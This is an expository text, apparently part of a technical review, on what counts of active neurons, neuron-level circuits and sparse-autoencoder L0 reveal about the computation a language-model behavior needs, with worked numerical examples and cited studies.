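Larger models were sparser, meaning that a smaller percentage of their neurons fired. In a T5 model with 32 layers, many of the middle layers had less than 1 percent of their neurons active. No layer of the shallower models was that sparse. But when Li and colleagues widened the MLPs without changing anything else, the number of active neurons rose even as the percentage fell. Whether a wider model uses more or less of its MLPs therefore depends on whether we measure the number of active neurons or the percentage.

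### What a low count says about the task

Li and colleagues tested whether the percentages are low because text and images have a simple structure, which a trained network can capture with a few neurons at a time. To remove that structure from ViT's training data, they replaced some or all of the image labels with random ones and, in another experiment, replaced the images with random pixels. In every layer, fewer than 10 percent of neurons were active after training.

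They then generated an endless supply of random images with random labels, so the model never saw the same pair twice and couldn't memorize the answers. The model had nothing to learn, but the share of active neurons still fell far below 50 percent. It was highest in some middle layers, at roughly 10 to 20 percent.

A low count of active neurons is therefore weak evidence that a task needs little computation, since the count is also low when the task has no solution. Much of the fall from 50 percent seems to come from training itself, although the data had some effect. With entirely random labels, for example, the early layers became sparser and the later ones denser.

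Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation for this, which is simplest for a network trained to reduce its squared error. Suppose the last layer's output is a sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each a is a neuron's activation and each v is the list of weights through which that neuron affects the output. The loss is half the squared distance between this output and the target y. Its gradient with respect to one positive activation aᵢ is

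vᵢ · (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … − y)

At the start of training, the v's are random with mean zero, and independent of y and each other. Every term therefore averages to zero except the neuron's product with itself, which leaves aᵢ times the average squared length of vᵢ. This is always positive, so reducing the activation reduces the loss on average. An active neuron initially adds noise to the output, and training begins by reducing its activation. The argument applies only at the start because the weights soon depend on the labels.

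Training settings also affect how many of a network's neurons fire. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons in each MLP and counted the neurons that fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. With the same data and architecture, 37.4 percent of first-layer neurons fired when the peak learning rate (the size of the training steps) was 0.001, and 13.3 percent fired when it was 0.003.

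They also tested whether the number of neurons in use shows how much capacity the model needs. The first layer of one trained model used 7,455 of its 32,768 neurons over a batch. They then trained a new model with only as many neurons in each layer as the first model had used there. If the task had required all those neurons, the new model should have used nearly all of them. Its first layer used only 1,364, or 18 percent, and the model performed substantially worse. In every layer, the new model used roughly the same share of its neurons as the first model had, which suggests that this share reflects how these networks train more than how many neurons the task needs.

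### Choosing a cutoff in current models

Most current language models don't use ReLU. Their MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the same input. The neuron's activation is

(u · x) × SiLU(g · x)

where x is the input and u and g are the neuron's two sets of weights. SiLU multiplies a number z by a fraction between 0 and 1, called its sigmoid, which is close to 1 when z is large and close to 0 when z is very negative. SiLU turns −1 into about −0.27 and −5 into about −0.03, while ReLU would turn both into 0. Some models use GELU, which has a similar shape. Almost every neuron in such a model has a nonzero activation on every token, so counting nonzero activations gives nearly the whole network.

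Researchers therefore have to decide how small an activation must be before they treat it as zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) uses a rule called top-p. The rule keeps the activations with the largest absolute values until those values add up to a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if six neurons have activations of 6, −2, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their absolute values add up to 10. The rule keeps two neurons when p = 0.8, three when p = 0.9 and four when p = 0.95.

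To choose p, they lowered it until the model's performance suffered. They define *critical sparsity* as the largest share of activations that the rule can set to zero while the model keeps at least 99 percent of its original accuracy. The count is therefore a kind of ablation result with its own threshold, although the rule selects neurons by activation size, not by their effect on the answer.

The table uses pretrained models' critical sparsities, averaged over nine question-answering and text-completion tasks. The last column is the share of neurons kept times the number of MLP neurons in the model.

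| Model | Share of neurons kept | Approximate number kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 49.8% | 89,000 |
| Gemma3-4B | 41.4% | 144,000 |
| Gemma3-12B | 30.5% | 225,000 |
| Gemma3-27B | 25.9% | 345,000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.6% | 73,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.1% | 221,000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.8% | 114,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% | 207,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.3% | 608,000 |

Larger models generally needed a smaller share of their neurons, with some exceptions in the Qwen family. The number needed still rose with model size. From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, the share roughly halved while the number almost quadrupled.

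These shares are far above the 3 percent in T5-Base, but the two figures measure different things. A ReLU neuron counts as active if its activation is at all positive, while top-p discards small activations as long as accuracy holds up. Szatkowski and colleagues also consider their sparsities lower bounds, because a rule tailored to each layer might remove more. The numbers in the table are therefore upper bounds, like the edge counts in earlier sections.

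The count also depends on which number represents the neuron. In Gemma3-27B, the rule could remove 74 percent of the final activations, 53 percent of the gate values (the outputs of GELU, which Gemma uses instead of SiLU) and 42 percent of the numbers that multiply the gate values. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can also change the count. It lowered the share of neurons that Gemma3-27B needed from 25.9 to 16.0 percent and raised the share for Qwen2.5-3B from 28.8 to 40.2 percent.

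When the researchers used one value of p throughout a model, most middle layers had similar sparsity, but some early layers differed. A few layers of Gemma3-27B looked extremely sparse in their gate values, probably because a handful of values were enormous. If one activation is 990 and a hundred others are 0.1 each, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only the first. The other hundred may still matter, because top-p measures only their share of the total.

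The pattern across layers varies between models. In T5 and ViT, the first and last few layers had more active neurons than the middle ones. In LLaDA-8B, which writes a whole passage at once and refines it over several steps, the earliest and latest layers could lose the most activations.

### Whether the count changes with the input

If the number of active neurons measured the work a behavior requires, it should rise on harder inputs. Some recent models make this easier to check because their inactive neurons again output exactly zero. Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B, for example, uses squared ReLU in its 24 MLP blocks. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured its sparsity in *BitSparse* while developing a way to save memory during training.

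Zhu and colleagues ran the model on 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens and treated each sequence as a batch. On average, 92.73 percent of activations were exactly zero, and the lowest average for any batch was 91.76 percent. They call this extremely consistent, which it is for predicting memory use. But 8.24 percent of activations were nonzero in that lowest batch, compared with 7.27 percent on average, so about 13 percent more neurons fired.

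Individual layers varied more. In layer 51, an average of 6.4 percent of neurons were active, but the share reached 12.1 percent in one batch. Averaging over all 24 MLP blocks hides much of this variation.

Averaging over 4,096 tokens could hide even more. If half the tokens in every sequence activated 4 percent of the neurons and the other half activated 10.54 percent, every batch would average 7.27 percent and sparsity would appear constant. If tokens varied independently, the standard deviation of batch averages would be one sixty-fourth that of single tokens, since 64 is the square root of 4,096.

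The count can also stay steady while the set of neurons that fire changes. The table gives the share of neurons that fired in the model Wild and Anderson trained, over three lengths of text.

| Layer | On one token | Anywhere in 512 tokens | Anywhere in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
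| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The last layer used fewer neurons than the first on a single token but seven times as many over 8,192 tokens. The amount of text counted therefore determines which layer uses more of its capacity. A behavior tested on many prompts could involve nearly every neuron in the last layer, even though only about 1,000 fire at a time.

A direct test of the link with difficulty would compare the number of neurons that fire on each token with how hard that token is to predict, which can't be done with batch averages. Szatkowski and colleagues come closer by measuring critical sparsity separately for each task. The models tended to tolerate losing more neurons on tasks where they were more accurate, but the researchers found no clear trend.

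Some of their results don't fit the usual idea of difficulty. LLaDA-8B could lose about 81 percent of its activations on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and 63 percent on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. It could lose only 51 percent on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. The threshold of 99 percent accuracy may partly explain this, because a few changed answers are enough to cross it. Some models also varied little between tasks. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token to 8 of 128 experts per layer, the experts' average sparsity was very similar on every task.

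### Firing and being needed

A count of active neurons includes any neuron that fires, whether or not it affects the answer. A made-up network with five neurons shows how much this count can differ from the number of neurons a behavior needs. The network has to output "are" after a plural subject and "is" after a singular one, and the two kinds of subject are equally common. Its score is the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is".

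Neuron A is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. Neuron B is always 5. Neuron C computes A + B − 5, with negative results set to zero. Neuron D is always 3, but nothing uses it. Neuron E is 0 for a plural subject and 1 for a singular one. The score is 4 × C − 4 × E, which is 4 on a plural prompt. The table shows the effect of ablating each neuron individually on that prompt.

| Neuron | Activation on the plural prompt | Average activation | Score with the neuron at its average | Score with the neuron at zero |
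|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

Neurons A, B, C and D fire. Neuron D does not affect the score, so it belongs in a count of active neurons but not in a circuit.

Neuron B matters only under zero ablation. Setting B to zero stops C from ever firing, but replacing it with its average changes nothing, because B has the same value on every prompt. An experimenter who uses mean ablation will therefore leave B out of the circuit, even though the circuit depends on B's constant value.

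Neuron E doesn't fire on the plural prompt, but it still matters under average ablation. It would fire if the subject were singular, so its inactivity indicates that the subject is plural. Raising it to its average of 0.5 pushes the score toward "is". A count of active neurons can therefore leave out neurons that the behavior depends on.

A neuron that never fires on any prompt is a safer candidate for removal. At step 50,000 of a million-step training run, Wild and Anderson identified the neurons that hadn't fired in the current batch, about 30 percent of the total, and held them at zero for the rest of the run. Accuracy was statistically no different from that of an ordinary run. When they instead removed the same share of neurons at random, performance collapsed.

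### Circuits made of single neurons

To find out which neurons matter for a behavior, researchers can search for a circuit whose nodes are neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In a typical pair of prompts, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", while the counterfactual "The secretary near the cars" should continue with "has". They used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs for finding the circuit and 40 more for testing it.

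Their search uses relevance patching (RelP), the scoring method that Li and Subramani compared with EAP-IG. It estimates the effect of each neuron as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activation.
2. Work backward from the logit difference on the original prompt to get a gradient for each neuron, while treating three quantities as constants. These are the number by which each layer rescales its input, the weights that determine where each attention head attends, and the sigmoid inside SiLU.
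3. Halve the gradient wherever a gated MLP multiplies two numbers that both depend on its input.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activations on the two prompts, and average the result over all the pairs.
5. Keep the k neurons with the highest scores and test them in the original, unmodified model.

The constants in step 2 prevent an error that can occur with ordinary gradients. SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, when z is about −1.28. Its gradient is zero there, so an ordinary gradient method attributes none of the output to the input. Holding the sigmoid at its current value of about 0.22 turns SiLU into a line through zero with a slope of 0.22. Multiplying this slope by −1.28 gives −0.28, the full output.

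The halving in step 3 prevents double counting. Suppose a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, and both numbers are proportional to the same input. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives 2 × 3 for the first number and 3 × 2 for the second, a total of 12, so halving it gives the neuron's actual output of 6.

RelP needs one backward pass, whereas the researchers used ten for integrated gradients, the averaging method behind EAP-IG.

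Arora and colleagues tested each circuit in two ways. To measure faithfulness, they held every neuron outside the circuit at its average. To measure *completeness*, they ablated the circuit and kept the rest, as in the *kill* measure described earlier. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, where a completeness of 0 means that the neurons outside the circuit can't produce the behavior by themselves. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests.

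Good completeness helps rule out the hidden backups discussed in the previous section. If the other neurons can't produce the behavior, every set of neurons that can must include at least one of the 200, but 200 is still only an upper bound.

Circuit size depends heavily on which numbers count as neurons. Much of the earlier work, including the MIB benchmark, used the numbers in an MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, before the final multiplication mixes them. When they scored both with integrated gradients, the circuits made of inner activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of outputs.

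They suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each inner neuron separately, which favors giving individual neurons distinct roles. Each number in the output vector combines contributions from thousands of neurons. One inner neuron that matters can therefore affect many output numbers, so a circuit built from those numbers must include many of them.

Inner neurons also did about as well as the features of sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had adopted because they expected single neurons to be poor units. The neuron circuits were somewhat larger than the feature circuits when scored with integrated gradients, but about the same size when scored with RelP. The apparent advantage of features therefore came partly from the choice of neurons and partly from the scoring method.

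### What the 200 neurons leave out

In the figure of 200, the same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes, so the number of distinct neurons could be lower. The figure also covers only MLP neurons and leaves out the attention heads, which keep running during the test. At least some of those heads must carry information about the subject to the position where the model chooses the verb.

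The count also leaves out whatever is the same on every prompt, such as the fact that a verb comes next, because the average activations supply it. Arora and colleagues also tried setting the omitted neurons to zero, in an experiment that found circuits without counterfactual prompts. Inner neurons still gave the smallest circuits and RelP still did better than integrated gradients, so these comparisons don't depend on ablating with averages, though the number of neurons needed could.

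A small number of neurons can also have very many connections. To find edges, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which allow up to about 500,000 edges. Their best method needed roughly 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. Some of the GPT-2 small circuits described earlier reached 0.85 with 200 or 300 edges, but those edges connected whole heads and MLP blocks. Subject-verb agreement seems to use a tiny part of Llama 3.1 8B when measured in neurons, but it looks far larger than any of the GPT-2 circuits when measured in edges.

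The researchers also traced how an instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. This time they kept every neuron whose attribution score was at least 0.5 percent of the total for the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons. They sorted 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. But changing the activations of the group associated with the word "state" didn't alter the model's top answer, so even a high attribution score doesn't guarantee that a neuron is needed. We can't tell from the count of 257 whether this question takes more computation than choosing a verb, because the researchers selected the neurons with a score cutoff and not with a faithfulness threshold.

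Llama 3.1 8B is one of the few models with both kinds of count. At critical sparsity it keeps about 221,000 neurons per token, or about 1.3 million activations over a six-token prompt. The agreement circuit has about 200, several thousand times fewer. Part of this difference arises because a neuron can fire strongly without affecting the answer, but the tests also differ. Top-p sets the discarded neurons to zero, and the remaining ones must preserve accuracy on nine varied tasks. The agreement test sets all neurons outside the circuit to their average values, which helps the circuit, and the circuit only has to choose between two forms of a verb.

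### When zeros could save work

The number of active neurons tracks the number of necessary operations more closely than circuit size does, because hardware could skip every multiplication by zero. Li and colleagues calculate that this would reduce the operations in the second half of a ReLU MLP from 2 × d × n to 2 × d × s, where d is the width of the residual stream, n is the number of neurons and s is the number that fire. In the T5-Base training run they measured, 2.7 percent of neurons were active, so this step would need less than 3 percent of its usual operations.

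Computation is harder to skip in the first half of the MLP, because the network normally has to compute every neuron's weighted sum to find out which are positive. Li and colleagues suggest approximate search methods that could find the neurons likely to be positive without computing every sum. They also trained models that keep only the k largest activations in each MLP. In the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters, skipping the zeros in the second half reduced the time per token by about 10 percent when k was at most 128. They expect larger savings with better hardware support.

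On this kind of hardware, a token that activated fewer neurons would take fewer operations, and a speed prior depends on that link. The saving would depend on how many neurons fire, including those like D that don't affect the answer. A behavior with a circuit of 200 neurons would take no fewer operations than one with a circuit of 2,000 if the same number of neurons fired for both.

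## What the L0 of a sparse autoencoder counts

The L0 of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the number of its features that are active on a token. Unlike neurons, these features are part of a second network that researchers train after the original one. The original network never computes them, so no hardware could make it run faster by skipping the inactive ones. L0 can at most describe how much the activations contain at one point in the original network, and it also depends heavily on how the researchers built the SAE.

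An SAE has two halves. The encoder gives each feature a score,

zᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ

where x is the activation vector from the model, eᵢ is the feature's list of encoder weights, b is a constant vector and cᵢ is a constant number. A selection rule then turns the scores into activations f₁ to fₙ and sets most of them to zero. The decoder combines the remaining features into the reconstruction x̂, using the weighted sum of directions given earlier. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², and some designs add a penalty for using many features.

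The encoder and the selection rule alone determine the count. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE's decoder can learn the correct direction for a concept while the matching encoder score is almost never high enough for the feature to be selected. L0 then hardly ever includes that concept, even though it is in the dictionary.

### What sets the count in each design

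The oldest design uses an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the activations to the training loss. If a single feature has a direction of length 1 and an ideal activation of a, training minimizes (a − f)² + λf, where f is the activation the autoencoder gives it. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, an activation of 4 shrinks to 3, and one of 0.9 becomes zero. A larger λ therefore lowers L0 but also shrinks the activations that remain above zero. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured shrinkage of about 25 percent at an L0 of about 22.

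Researchers usually adjust λ until they get the L0 they want. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a controller that adjusts λ automatically during training.

TopK SAEs keep the k highest scores on each token and set the rest to zero instead of using a penalty, so the user chooses L0 directly. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on Gemma-2-2B, and the TopK SAE trained with k = 20 had a measured L0 of exactly 20.

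Under TopK, L0 can't differ between behaviors. With k = 60, it is 60 both when the model chooses between "Anna" and "Paul" and when it adds two numbers. Adding the counts over a prompt doesn't separate them either, because any ten-token prompt gives 600. L0 can vary only when k is so large that fewer than k features have positive scores. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) reports this in Pythia-160M at k = 640, but not at 320 or below.

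BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of B tokens, keeping the B × k highest scores, so k is only the average per token. After training, researchers replace this rule with one fixed threshold for all features, and the average can then differ from k. Stępień and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on an image model with k = 100 and measured an L0 of 108.3. They used different sets of images for training and measurement, which may explain part of the difference.

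JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. A feature's activation equals its score if the score is above the threshold, and is zero otherwise. A penalty coefficient determines how high the thresholds rise.

A made-up SAE with six features shows how much the rule matters. On token 1, the scores are 5, 3, 0.4, −0.2, −1 and 0.1. On token 2, they are 4, 3.5, 3, 2, 0.3 and −1.

| Selection rule | Active on token 1 | Active on token 2 |
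|---|---|---|
| Keep every positive score (L1 designs) | 4 | 5 |
| TopK, k = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| BatchTopK, average of 3 | 2 | 4 |
| JumpReLU, with a threshold of 2.5 for the fourth feature and 1 for the others | 2 | 3 |

In practice the scores would differ too, because each design trains its own encoder. Depending on the rule, token 2 has as many active features as token 1 or up to twice as many.

In every design except TopK, the number of active features can vary between behaviors, but the researchers choose the average, either directly or through a penalty. An average L0 of 60 over ordinary text is therefore mostly a property of the SAE. But if the same BatchTopK SAE had an L0 of 50 on one behavior and 75 on another, the difference could reflect the model.

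### Whether there is a right L0

Most work on SAEs treats L0 as a free choice between a shorter description and a more accurate one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with any other value learns the wrong features. If they are right and researchers can find that value, L0 could measure something about the model.

They began with artificial activations made by adding up known features, so they knew the average number active at once, which they call the true L0. Their smallest example had five features, each active 40 percent of the time, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature tended to be active along with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. They then started another SAE from the correct answer and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that answer, and its versions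 of the other four features each picked up some of the first one. When the first feature instead tended to be inactive when the others were active, they picked up a negative amount of it.

The squared error causes this. Suppose two features each have an activation of 1 when active. On 40 percent of inputs only feature 1 is active, on another 40 percent both are, and on the remaining 20 percent neither is. The true L0 is 1.2, but the SAE can use only one feature at a time.

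| Direction the SAE learns for feature 1 | Error when only feature 1 is active | Error when both are active | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone (correct) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| A 60/40 mixture of the two features | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The mixture does not match the true features but reconstructs the activations much better, so training favors it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that, for simplified TopK SAEs, a small change away from the correct dictionary lowers the reconstruction error if some inputs have more active features than the SAE may use.

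In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, they trained SAEs with L0s of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature correctly. At 5, every learned feature was a mixture of true features. At 18, the SAE also mixed features, although many were still correct. An SAE with more activations than it needs can, for instance, represent one true feature as the sum of two wrong directions without losing accuracy.

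The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary limited to five features at a time had a squared error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and here they would have rejected the correct dictionary on that basis.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign that an SAE is mixing features. If many decoder directions have absorbed some of the same feature, they should be slightly similar to each other. They measured this by averaging the absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions, where 0 means that two directions are at right angles. If two directions that should be at right angles have each absorbed a third feature with a weight of 0.3, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the artificial examples, the average was lowest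 when the SAE's L0 matched the true L0.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best on more than 100 tests of whether a few features could identify a property of the text. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate that the correct L0 is between 200 and 250. Most of the publicly available SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low.

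There is good evidence that a very low L0 damages an SAE, but weaker evidence that 200 to 250 is the correct value. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0s and was lowest somewhere in that range, not at the point where it began to rise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the measure to rule out bad values, not to find an exact one. They suspect that at an L0 of 750 some features were active too often and others too rarely, in which case no single L0 would be right for all of them.

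The claim about SAEs in common use also compares an estimate from a few layers with SAEs trained on many models. The correct L0 depends on dictionary size too. In the artificial example with 50 features, an SAE with room for only 25 did best near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active at once on average. An L0 below 100 may therefore be less of a problem for a small SAE than for a large one.

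An SAE with the correct L0 can still learn the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial activations with 3,200 features packed into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs matched these values, with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, recovered almost none of the true features, yet still explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered nearly all of the features in one of the two settings tested. This was an extreme test, since it packed 32 features into each dimension.

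A count can also be right on average because its errors cancel. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a more realistic set of 16,384 artificial features, some of which could be active only when a broader feature was, as "dog" requires "animal". They found that L0 controls a trade-off between precision (how often a feature's activation is correct) and recall (how often the SAE detects a true feature that is active). The true L0 was 34, which an SAE could match with 20 correct activations and 14 false ones while missing 14 features that were active.

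### Designs that let the count vary

Some recent SAEs let the number of active features vary with the input. Whether L0 measures complexity in these SAEs depends on what determines that number.

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) describes the selection rule as a way of allocating a total of M activations across a batch of B tokens. TopK gives each token the same share, M/B. Mutual Choice keeps the M highest scores anywhere in the batch, which is almost the same as BatchTopK. Feature Choice divides the M activations among the features, with more for common features than rare ones, and keeps the highest-scoring tokens for each feature.

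Suppose Feature Choice lets each of the six features in the earlier example be active on one token. The first and sixth features score higher on token 1 and the other four score higher on token 2, so token 1 has two active features and token 2 has four. The sixth feature is active on token 1 with a score of only 0.1 because its score on token 2 is even lower. During training, a token's count therefore depends partly on which other tokens are in the batch.

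Ayonrinde trained these SAEs on GPT-2 small and found that they preserved the model's predictions better than TopK SAEs with the same average L0. This suggests that some tokens need more features than others for a good reconstruction. Ayonrinde still chose the average L0, setting it to 0.8 percent of the number of features in the dictionary. The dictionaries ranged from 4 to 32 times the width of the model's activations, so the average L0 ranged from about 25 to 197.

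AdaptiveK links the count to the complexity of the text explicitly. Yao and colleagues built it as follows:

1. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate the complexity of 250,000 passages from 0 to 10, using criteria such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas.
2. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict the rating from the activation on the last token. For Pythia-70M, the correlation between the predictions and the ratings was 0.72.
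3. They converted the predicted rating c into a number of features with a fixed formula.
4. They trained a TopK SAE that used this number as k for each passage. At the end they trained the probe and the SAE together, with a penalty for moving the probe away from its original weights.

The formula in the third step is

k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) / (1 + exp(−s(c′ − 0.5)))

where c′ is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s controls how steeply k rises. Yao and colleagues set k_min to 20 and k_max to 320. If s were 6, a passage rated 0 would get 34 features, one rated 5 would get 170, and one rated 10 would get 306.

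Yao and colleagues report that k rises almost linearly with complexity, especially in larger models. AdaptiveK's formula makes k rise with the predicted rating, so this relationship is built into the method and is not a discovery about language models. They did discover that a linear probe can predict the ratings from the activations. The probe is more accurate in larger models, which would explain why k follows the ratings more closely there. In one of their examples, the counts in Pythia-160M range from 103 to 394, although the stated maximum is 320, so that example presumably used other settings.

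AdaptiveK had lower reconstruction errors than TopK SAEs at the same average L0, which is some indirect evidence that complex passages need more features. A stronger test would randomly shuffle the values of k among the passages. If the errors then rose, that would show that matching k to complexity caused the improvement.

In SoftSAE, introduced by Stępień and colleagues, a small network predicts from each activation how many features to use. Training rewards the network for reducing the reconstruction error and penalizes it if the average number of features exceeds a budget. The average is again a setting, but the differences between inputs come from the activations themselves rather than from outside ratings.

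The evidence that these differences track complexity consists mainly of examples. In an image model, pictures of a single bird against a plain background received few features, while crowded scenes and pictures containing text received many. When Stępień and colleagues removed content from complex images, the predicted number fell. It fell less when they covered the content with a black rectangle than when they blurred it or filled it in to match the background, apparently because the rectangle's sharp edges also counted as content.

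SoftSAE's count is therefore closer to a finding than AdaptiveK's, but it measures how much an activation contains. A short sum that takes the model many layers to work out could have a lower count than a crowded photograph with a trivial question about it.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE doesn't reproduce the activation exactly. The original is

x = x̂ + e

where e is the reconstruction error. The model uses the whole of x, but L0 counts only the features in x̂. Any information in e that affects the output is part of the computation but is missing from the count.

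The error can be large. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the TopK SAE that Stępień and colleagues trained with k = 20 explained only 83 percent of the variance in the activations. Raising k reduces the error, but with diminishing returns. On the image model, a TopK SAE explained 86.3 percent of the variance with 60 active features and 98.0 percent with 260.

The number of features needed depends on how much error is acceptable, just as circuit size depends on the faithfulness threshold. Among the sizes tested on the image model, explaining 90 percent of the variance took 100 features, 95 percent took 180, and 97 percent took 220.

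Variance is also a poor measure of how much a part of the activation affects the model's output. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, one with a variance of 100 that has no effect on the answer, and one with a variance of 1 that determines it. An SAE that captures only the first part explains 99 percent of the variance but loses the behavior. For this reason, Ayonrinde also measured how much of the model's predictive performance remains when x̂ replaces x.

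Adding features may not remove the whole error. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso review earlier work which found that part of the error may be nonlinear, and that language models represent some concepts as circles instead of single directions. The days of the week are the standard example. An SAE can approximate a circle with several directions, but the number depends on how close the approximation has to be, so there is no correct number of features to find.

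With TopK, every behavior has the same L0, so if the activations for one behavior contain more than those for another, the difference shows up as a worse reconstruction. To compare behaviors by feature count, one could fix the error instead, adding features on each token until the reconstruction explained, say, 90 percent of the activation. The number of features needed could differ between behaviors, but it would still count everything the activation contains, including what the behavior doesn't use.

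### From active features to features that matter

L0 counts all the features active in an activation, including those a given behavior doesn't use. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, the activation for the token "Canada" might combine features for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". All four count toward L0 even if the task is only to name the capital. L0 also covers only one position in one layer, while a behavior usually involves many positions and layers.

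A difference in L0 between two kinds of text can therefore reflect a difference in wording. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features that best distinguished reasoning from other text. Depending on the model, layer and data, between 30 and 78 percent of these features had more than half of their activation on a few tokens. A passage of reasoning could activate such features because it contains words like "therefore", whether or not the model is doing any extra reasoning.

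A feature with a clear meaning may also have no role in the computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys how networks store more features than they have dimensions, and stresses that a good description of when a feature is active doesn't show that the network uses it. The survey also reports that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

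Researchers count only the features that affect a behavior by combining SAEs with the methods used to find circuits. Samuel Marks and colleagues developed one such method, sparse feature circuits, in which the nodes are SAE features. They split the activations at many points in the model into features and an error, without changing the model's output. They then estimate each feature's effect on the output with a gradient, much as edge attribution patching does for edges, and discard every feature whose effect is below a cutoff.

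Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Canada is" and the counterfactual replaces "Canada" with "France". The score is the logit for "Ottawa" minus the logit for "Paris". The table, which is invented, lists the features active on "Canada". Each estimated effect is the feature's change in activation multiplied by the effect of one unit of activation on the score.

| Feature | Activation on "Canada" | Activation on "France" | Effect of one unit on the score | Estimated effect |
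|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| North America | 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Starts with C | 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Country | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Noun | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

L0 is 5 on this token, but with a cutoff of 0.1 the circuit includes only two of the five active features. It would include one with a cutoff of 1, and three with a cutoff of 0.01. As with the neurons in the previous section, the circuit omits a feature that is equally active on both prompts, such as "country". It can also include a feature that L0 doesn't count, such as a "France" feature that is active only on the counterfactual prompt.

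The two counts can differ greatly. If a model with 32 layers had an SAE with an L0 of 50 after each layer, a prompt of six tokens would have 9,600 active features. With relevance patching, the subject-verb agreement circuits described earlier needed only about 200 neurons, or a similar number of features.

To build an attribution graph, researchers replace the network's MLPs with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder feature therefore stands in for part of the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE feature describes what is present at one point. Researchers can then trace how features contribute to features in later layers and to the output, usually while holding the attention patterns fixed. Each graph describes one prompt, so a behavior tested on many prompts may involve more features than any single graph contains.

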